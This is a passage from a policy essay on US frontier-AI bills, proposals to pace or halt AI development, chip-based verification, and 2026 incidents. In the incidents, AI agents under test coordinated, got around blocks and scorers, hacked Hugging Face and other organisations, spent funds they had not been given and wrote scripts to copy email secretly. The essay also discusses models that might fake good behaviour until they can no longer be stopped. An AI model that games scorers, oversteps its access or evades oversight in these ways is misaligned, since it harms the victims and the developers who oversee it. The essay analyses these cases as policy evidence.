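A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. So if better methods let companies train dangerous models with fewer operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

The bill's incident-reporting rules are stricter than SB 53's. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, though the limit would still be 24 hours when lives are at imminent risk. They would have to report the theft of a model's trained parameters or the loss of control of a model even if nobody were hurt. The government would therefore be much more likely than under California's law to learn that an AI agent had broken into another company, although the bill does not define loss of control.

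Fines reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a year-long violation. That is far more than California's cap but much less than the $2 billion that company A gained by cutting its testing. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, and that order may matter more to a very rich company than the fine.

### Who keeps the power to go further

In return for these duties, the bill as introduced would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate those who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also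 sue developers under the federal act.

The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for only three years, and its own audit and transparency rules would have lapsed with the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Even that was too long for Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, who said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The July bill blocks fewer kinds of state law but has no expiry date, so a weak federal standard could constrain the states indefinitely.

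On 19 November Trahan published the outline of a redraft that addresses much of this objection. It would preserve state laws more protective than the federal act and override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The redraft raises a question posed in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) about who decides whether a state law is more protective. A state might require faster incident reports than Congress does but no audits. A court would then need to know whether to compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

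Industry would also lose the single set of rules it wanted. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that conflicting state requirements are especially hard on small businesses. He has a point about rules for ordinary online services, but the main duties in frontier safety laws do not apply to small businesses.

Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Ted Lieu, who will then join the House Democratic leadership, rejects any bill that stops states from going further and is drafting his own on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's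 redraft therefore looks closer than the July text to what the next House might pass.

### Licensed verifiers or a single agency

The FRONTIER Act separates two kinds of outside examination. An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. A verifier judges whether a very large developer's framework and precautions are good enough, and reports to the Under Secretary at least every six months.

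The bill treats precautions as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with $5 billion in expected benefits would pass if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $1 billion. At one in a hundred, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can reliably measure such a chance to within a factor of ten, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. They would also have to estimate the model's benefits across all its uses, which is the kind of knowledge Hayek thought no central authority could gather.

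A single agency would face the same difficulty, and Amodei would accept either arrangement. Private verifiers can pay salaries closer to those of the AI companies, and several verifiers can try different methods. Under the bill, each must explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and will lose its licence if they become obsolete. This partly solves the problem of fixed lists. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verifier model, welcomed the bill. It says its funding comes from philanthropists and none comes from corporations, though it has an interest in its own idea becoming law.

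The main weakness is that the developer chooses its verifier, so a verifier that fails a model may lose a customer. Rating agencies faced a similar risk before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk of losing control of an AI system, but auditors hired by AI companies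 have incentives similar to those of auditors hired by the factories.

The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this remedy. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary can order extra assessments to check their findings. But the bill lets developers choose their own verifiers. It also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. That removes another reason to be careful, though verifiers can still lose their licence.

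An agency would not depend on developers for business, and it could compare companies and use classified information more easily than private verifiers could. But it would depend on Congress for money and on the president for its leadership. It might also delegate the work. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Private verifiers are also subject to political influence, because the Under Secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, controls their licences. The best arrangement may be a mixture, in which the government assigns private verifiers and pays them from fees it charges developers.

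### The objection that this is too little

Safety advocates have criticised the narrow approach as too weak. One group complained that the June draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lieu and other Democrats who lead the party's commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

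Much of the complaint still applies to the July bill. A verifier can recommend corrections, and the developer must reply within 14 days, but the bill sets no specific penalty for a developer that does not make them. The Under Secretary might be able to add one by regulation. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model if a test found unacceptable risk, but the bill would let it do so only through an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

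The timetable is slow as well. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. The first report could come six months after that. If Trump signed the bill in January 2027, the first verifier's report might not arrive until January 2029, after the earlier date in Amodei's forecast.

Supporters can answer that narrow rules are the most likely to pass. At the conference Saxena covered, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that disclosure and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. A narrow law would also begin to supply the trained inspectors, workable tests and record of past incidents that stronger rules would need. Amodei similarly wants rules for the dangers now emerging and preparations to respond faster to new ones.

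This is a good answer if serious harm comes after smaller incidents that developers report and inspectors can study. It is much weaker if the first serious failure is itself catastrophic, or if it happens before the verifiers start work. Congress could reduce the second danger with little downside by shortening the deadlines and letting the Under Secretary lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

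## The case for slowing or halting development

Supporters of narrow rules would let development continue while auditors and regulators learn their work. Others think this leaves too little time and want governments to slow or stop frontier development. In a slowdown, companies keep improving their models, but more slowly. A conditional halt stops frontier development until there is good reason to think it can resume safely. A permanent ban would rule out superintelligence whatever later research found. Many supporters of a slowdown, including Amodei, oppose a halt.

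### Slowing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to pace automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

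OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In its endorsement, OpenAI placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". Altman sounded more worried in a podcast interview after the hack, saying that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

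On 12 September, Amodei went further and asked for an actual slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its successors. If AI systems come to design better ones with little human involvement (recursive self-improvement), researchers may no longer be able to understand or control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, equally out of control, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not derive this forecast from a published calculation.

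He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because nobody will trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive or hack in any serious way, which left safety researchers little to study. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

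On 30 November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build the next one, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that regulators could also block the training or internal use of a dangerous model; in June he had asked only for power over releases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days and postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

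Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, thought the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had first thought Amodei was suggesting that the driver slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but now thought the suggested speed was closer to 85.

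Some arithmetic supports Häggström about the voluntary wait but makes the proposed law look better. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei wants. Both totals are upper limits, because a developer could keep using its previous model for research while it waited.

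A slowdown may be hard to define. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when a country's developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, though he has proposed no values. But Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure where the frontier is, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Musk doubted that research would slow at all and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

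### How far Amodei has moved

In January Amodei had called it untenable to stop AI development or even to slow it substantially. If one company stopped, he argued, others would build the same systems nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He allowed that democracies could slow development modestly if export controls on chips held their rivals back.

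By September he wanted a substantial slowdown, and by the end of November he wanted the law to enforce it. He said the speed of progress and the Hugging Face attack had changed his mind. His view of a halt has barely changed. In November he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

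In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) found no explanation of why Amodei holds this belief or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. The public record answers that only partly. An earlier bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and says that Hassabis would support a pause on similar terms. If China were Amodei's only objection to a halt, he could say the same as Hassabis, but his other two objections would apply even if China stopped.

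His commercial interest has also grown. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published the November essay, and he had written in September that developers could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage. Smaller companies complained about this. But delaying a new model by six weeks just before a stock listing is unlikely to impress investors unless they expect the rest of the industry to follow.

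### A halt with conditions and a ban without them

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Under the proposal, governments would lift the prohibition only once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, wrote that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

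Russell's description fits the statement's wording, but the conditions are hard to meet. The statement does not name a body that would decide when scientists agree, and AI researchers now disagree sharply about the danger. A prohibition on these terms could last for decades even if no one intended it to. In *Say No To Reckless AI*, the campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans repeats both conditions and would also forbid systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down.

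The public seems to prefer a conditional halt to a permanent one. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* describes a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for the prohibition when it published its poll, and few respondents will have considered what enforcing one would involve.

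*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running and had rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk describes the regulator as a cabinet-level agency. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident-tracking site, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). Sanders was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, as Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The campaign group Irreplaceable also wants a pause.

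The main difficulty with the bill is how it defines superintelligence. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The Future of Life Institute's definition is a much stricter test, requiring a system to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The bill does not say whether to compare a system with an average person or an expert, so a prosecutor could plausibly argue that some models already on sale qualify. Developers who misjudged whether a model qualified would risk prison. The bill's other definition, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to the danger its sponsors fear but much harder to test for.

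Amodei's November outline resembles a conditional halt in one respect. If regulators could block the training of any model whose capabilities had outrun its safety measures, frontier development would stop whenever every leading developer failed that test. But Amodei would let training continue until a regulator found a problem, while the October signatories would forbid it until scientists were satisfied. Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote in reply to Amodei, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

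### The argument for a halt

The fullest case for stopping comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development worldwide. Many people who want a halt think the danger is less certain than that. A version that both groups could accept runs as follows:

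1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure that a superintelligent system would pursue the goals its makers intended.
3. A superintelligent system with other goals could defeat attempts to stop it, and humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future.
4. Decisive evidence of the danger may arrive only with the disaster.
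5. Transparency, testing and a slower pace will not reliably stop developers in time.
6. Governments can enforce a halt, at a cost that the danger justifies.

If all six are true, governments should stop frontier development before anyone has proved that it is dangerous.

The second premise depends on how companies make these systems. Programmers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its answers score well in training, rather than writing its goals into it. A model can score well for reasons nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who had many descendants but produced a species that invented contraception. Amodei agrees that training can go wrong but thinks careful developers can find and correct the faults. He therefore denies that the problem is beyond current researchers, and he rejects the fifth and sixth premises.

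Kapoor and Narayanan reject the first and third. They expect AI to spread slowly, and they do not think intelligence alone gives a system power over people who have refused to grant it any. Trump rejects the third more bluntly, calling the whole idea a hoax. Thierer's position conflicts mainly with the conclusion, because he would not restrict a technology before it posed a concrete, near-term threat, even if the evidence might come too late.

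The fourth premise most clearly distinguishes the argument for a halt from those for the narrower proposals. When a weak system misbehaves, its developers can switch it off and retrain it, so its failures are survivable. A much stronger system might recognise a test and behave well until nobody could stop it. Methods that researchers had developed on systems that could not escape would then get their first real test on one that could, and Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would get only one attempt.

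The Hugging Face attack is evidence for both sides of this debate. It was a visible failure that did fairly little damage and came well before any catastrophe, which is what supporters of narrow rules hope will happen. It led Amodei to change his policy and made Altman consider slowing down. But the agents were weak enough for people to stop, so the attack revealed little about what a system too capable to stop would do.

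Relying too heavily on the fourth premise is also risky, because if good behaviour in tests is no evidence of safety, no number of safe models could show that the fear was mistaken. The premise gives governments a reason not to wait for certainty, but they still need independent grounds for believing the second and third premises. Those grounds are currently mostly theoretical, supported by experiments and incidents with much weaker systems.

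### If only America stopped

The sixth premise is easiest to test for a halt by the United States alone, which would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Democrats are also divided. *AI's economic reckoning*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, contrasts those who would freeze data centre construction with moderates such as Representative Josh Gottheimer, who worries about losing the race with China.

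The fear of losing that race may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. The article suggests adding two months, since American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while before release.

The gap is that small largely because Chinese companies copy American ones. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies close about half of that lead through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. They can also adopt techniques that American companies have already paid to discover, and buy training material more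 cheaply once it is a few months old. If American companies released new models six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy them. ChinaTalk therefore expects that release delays would probably preserve the American lead. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates are uncertain, particularly for distillation, where researchers have little direct evidence. They also support a slowdown much better than a halt. Chinese companies would progress more slowly without new American models to copy, but if America stopped indefinitely, they would eventually overtake it. A unilateral halt would therefore delay superintelligence without preventing it. Supporters might accept that if researchers used the delay well, but the companies and scientists with the most experience of frontier models would have stopped building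 them.

Sanders has tried to deal with this problem. His bill with Casar would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). His separate bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause the building of data centres would ban exports of AI chips to any country without similar protections, including China (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). The export ban would slow Chinese companies too, and give China a reason to adopt its own rules.

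### Getting China to agree

Neither government welcomed Amodei's proposal in September. Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, called the proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Both reactions appear in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

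The Chinese complaint was partly fair. Amodei wanted to cooperate with China on safety but also to deny it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. On those terms, China would agree to slow down while America kept its lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both countries.

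The two governments have at least begun to talk. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a new series of talks called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. (The Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", *The Express Tribune* reported.) The two governments also have a modest precedent in their November 2024 agreement not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI (*AI race needs a brake pedal*, The Korea Times, 2026).

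A hotline would help if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers and somebody had to explain quickly that it was an accident. It would not oblige either side to slow AI development or admit inspectors. The nuclear agreement was also easier to make, because neither government wanted to give up those decisions.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

An agreement on AI would have to survive attempts to cheat. Inspectors cannot easily find software, but they may be able to find the hardware that trained it. Nvidia designs most of the chips for frontier training, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The finished chips are concentrated too. The Korea Times reports that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent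 and the European Union 5 per cent.

This partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium in a nuclear bomb. Chips are a bottleneck for training a frontier model, though a much weaker one for running a copy. China is also building its own chip industry, so chips may become less of a bottleneck if negotiations take many years.

The draft international agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 relies heavily on controlling chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that agreed to ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common data-centre chip, would have to move to a registered site where inspectors could check how it was used. Inspectors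 would also monitor the factories that make new chips. People could keep using existing AI systems that were safe.

The limit on unregistered chips is low enough to make small-scale cheating slow. An H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so sixteen would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A country that wanted to train a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations within a year would have to hide about 8,000 H100s, along with their power supply and cooling. Intelligence agencies might well find a site of that size, but they would have more trouble finding many small sites, or chips that smugglers had moved before the count began.

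A fixed limit on computing also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At the central rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about four and a half years, which MIRI's limit would allow. Across the plausible range, that point would come in anywhere from less than three years to almost eight.

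MIRI proposes banning much of the research that produces these savings and letting a technical body change the limits. Verification would then be much more intrusive, because an idea for training a model more efficiently may fit on a few pages and is harder to track than large shipments of expensive chips. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites, but inspectors could not be confident that they had found every small group doing banned research. The ban would also make ordinary scientific work illegal, a heavier burden on people outside the frontier companies than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

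Open-weight models would also limit what a halt could achieve. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models "lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months". Even if every government imposed a halt tomorrow, people would still have copies of models only months behind the best, and could adapt them with far less computing power than it took to train them. A halt could still prevent the next, more dangerous generation, but it could do little about misuse of models already in circulation, and each month before a halt adds stronger ones.

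Finally, the coalition would have to deal with countries that refused to join. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that governments should be prepared to destroy an illegal data centre if diplomacy fails, even in a country with nuclear weapons. If they are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, the risk of war may be worth taking. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred could reasonably fear the enforcement more than the AI.

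A verified halt by the United States and China therefore looks technically possible, though only for some years, and politically infeasible for now. MIRI concedes that governments lack the will. Governments could still start registering large groups of chips and testing inspection methods, much as the July letter requested, without first agreeing to stop. The register would be easier to build now than after companies have sold millions more chips.

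## What harm has been shown and who can prevent it

The case for any of these policies depends partly on how much damage frontier AI has already done. In the clearest documented cases from 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were training or testing them. The intrusions had real victims, but nobody appears to have been physically hurt.

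### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the resulting attack to a research model it had never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was selling a version of that model to the public.

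METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible test tasks, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR thinks they broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

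Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its internal systems. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve the agents' scores, because the real scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

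OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. They made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

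METR's investigation is the best outside check on OpenAI's account, but OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information. That scope excluded most of the earlier warnings and OpenAI's handling of the incident. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They acknowledged being under pressure because a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stood by their conclusions.

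### Three more organisations and a health portal

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. At one, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into its network. The third organisation lost control of an internet-connected application.

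Anthropic and a contractor had mistakenly left the test machines online, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its own evidence only partly supports it. In all four runs against the first organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and continued attacking. A newer model stopped when it realised its target was real, which is encouraging, though Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a person's private information on an outside system after trying and failing to abort, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

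These models were at least taking hacking tests. The OpenAI agent that broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been asked only to research medical spending. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

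| Victim (developer) | Intrusion | Developer found it | Developer told the victim | Victim had already noticed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Yes | OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but one could not be reached | No, in the two cases known | Anthropic |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | No | Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) |

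*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page, the earliest from January. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had tried to block it. In another, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases, the agent's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was permitted or ethical. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

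Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340. Manifold Security, which sells protection against misbehaving agents, counted only 59 between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The two organisations evidently count different things. Both counts also depend on what people report, so they can rise because agents behave worse or because more people are looking.

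### From small damage to large

All of these incidents fell far short of a catastrophe as California's law defines it. A regulator that looked only at losses so far would have little reason to restrict frontier AI more than other software. Ordinary criminals have done far more damage to Australians' privacy. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists a 2022 breach at the insurer Medibank that exposed the personal and health data of about 9.7 million people.

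The incidents are more worrying as evidence about control. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, said it "might be the last one we get". Stuart Russell said at a conference in November that significant losses of control were already happening and could easily spread from computer networks to financial markets. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can work together without anyone telling them to, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for days.

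The attack is much weaker evidence that agents will try to seize power. The agents were working towards a passing score, and many stopped when their test runs ended. The models also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic put on their public products, which both companies say would have detected or blocked the behaviour. If that is right, the danger to the public is smaller than the attack suggests, but the companies are judging their own safeguards. The Medicare case rules out the most reassuring explanation, that agents hack only when given a hacking task.

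A score-seeking agent could still do great harm if it had access to something more important than a statistics portal. The incidents therefore support measures that limit what agents can reach and how long they can run unnoticed.

### Who was in a position to prevent it

Hugging Face's response gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. The company used AI to help detect the attack and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. A ban on powerful open-weight models would have made this defence harder.

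But Hugging Face is a technology company with unusual AI expertise. Australia's government did not notice the Medicare intrusion, and neither did the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. For now, the developer is often the only one that can see what its agents are doing.

A power to block releases probably would not have prevented any of these break-ins, because they happened during the companies' own training and tests. Rules on companies' internal use of their models are more relevant. A verifier of the kind the FRONTIER Act would require might have taken the June alert more seriously than the staff on call did. But the bill would allow 14 days for a reply, so OpenAI could have answered an objection made on 27 June as late as 11 July, the day the agents broke into Hugging Face.

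Government testers can find some problems themselves. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during its evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Of the 19 recorded actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Such tests give governments evidence without relying on companies to disclose problems, but governments cannot use them to see what happens inside a company between tests.

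### The biology trial

Some fear that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks resembling the work needed to produce a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

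Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95 per cent range for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better. A six-point improvement would have almost doubled the completion rate. The researchers would have needed about 640 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

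The intermediate results, however, slightly favoured participants with AI, who did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without AI. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI was a clear hindrance, to 2.6.

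The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. It also shows that a model's high scores on written biology questions are a poor guide to what its users can do in a laboratory. It provides much less evidence about trained biologists, who may need help with only one difficult step, or about newer models. Models improved a great deal in the following year, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

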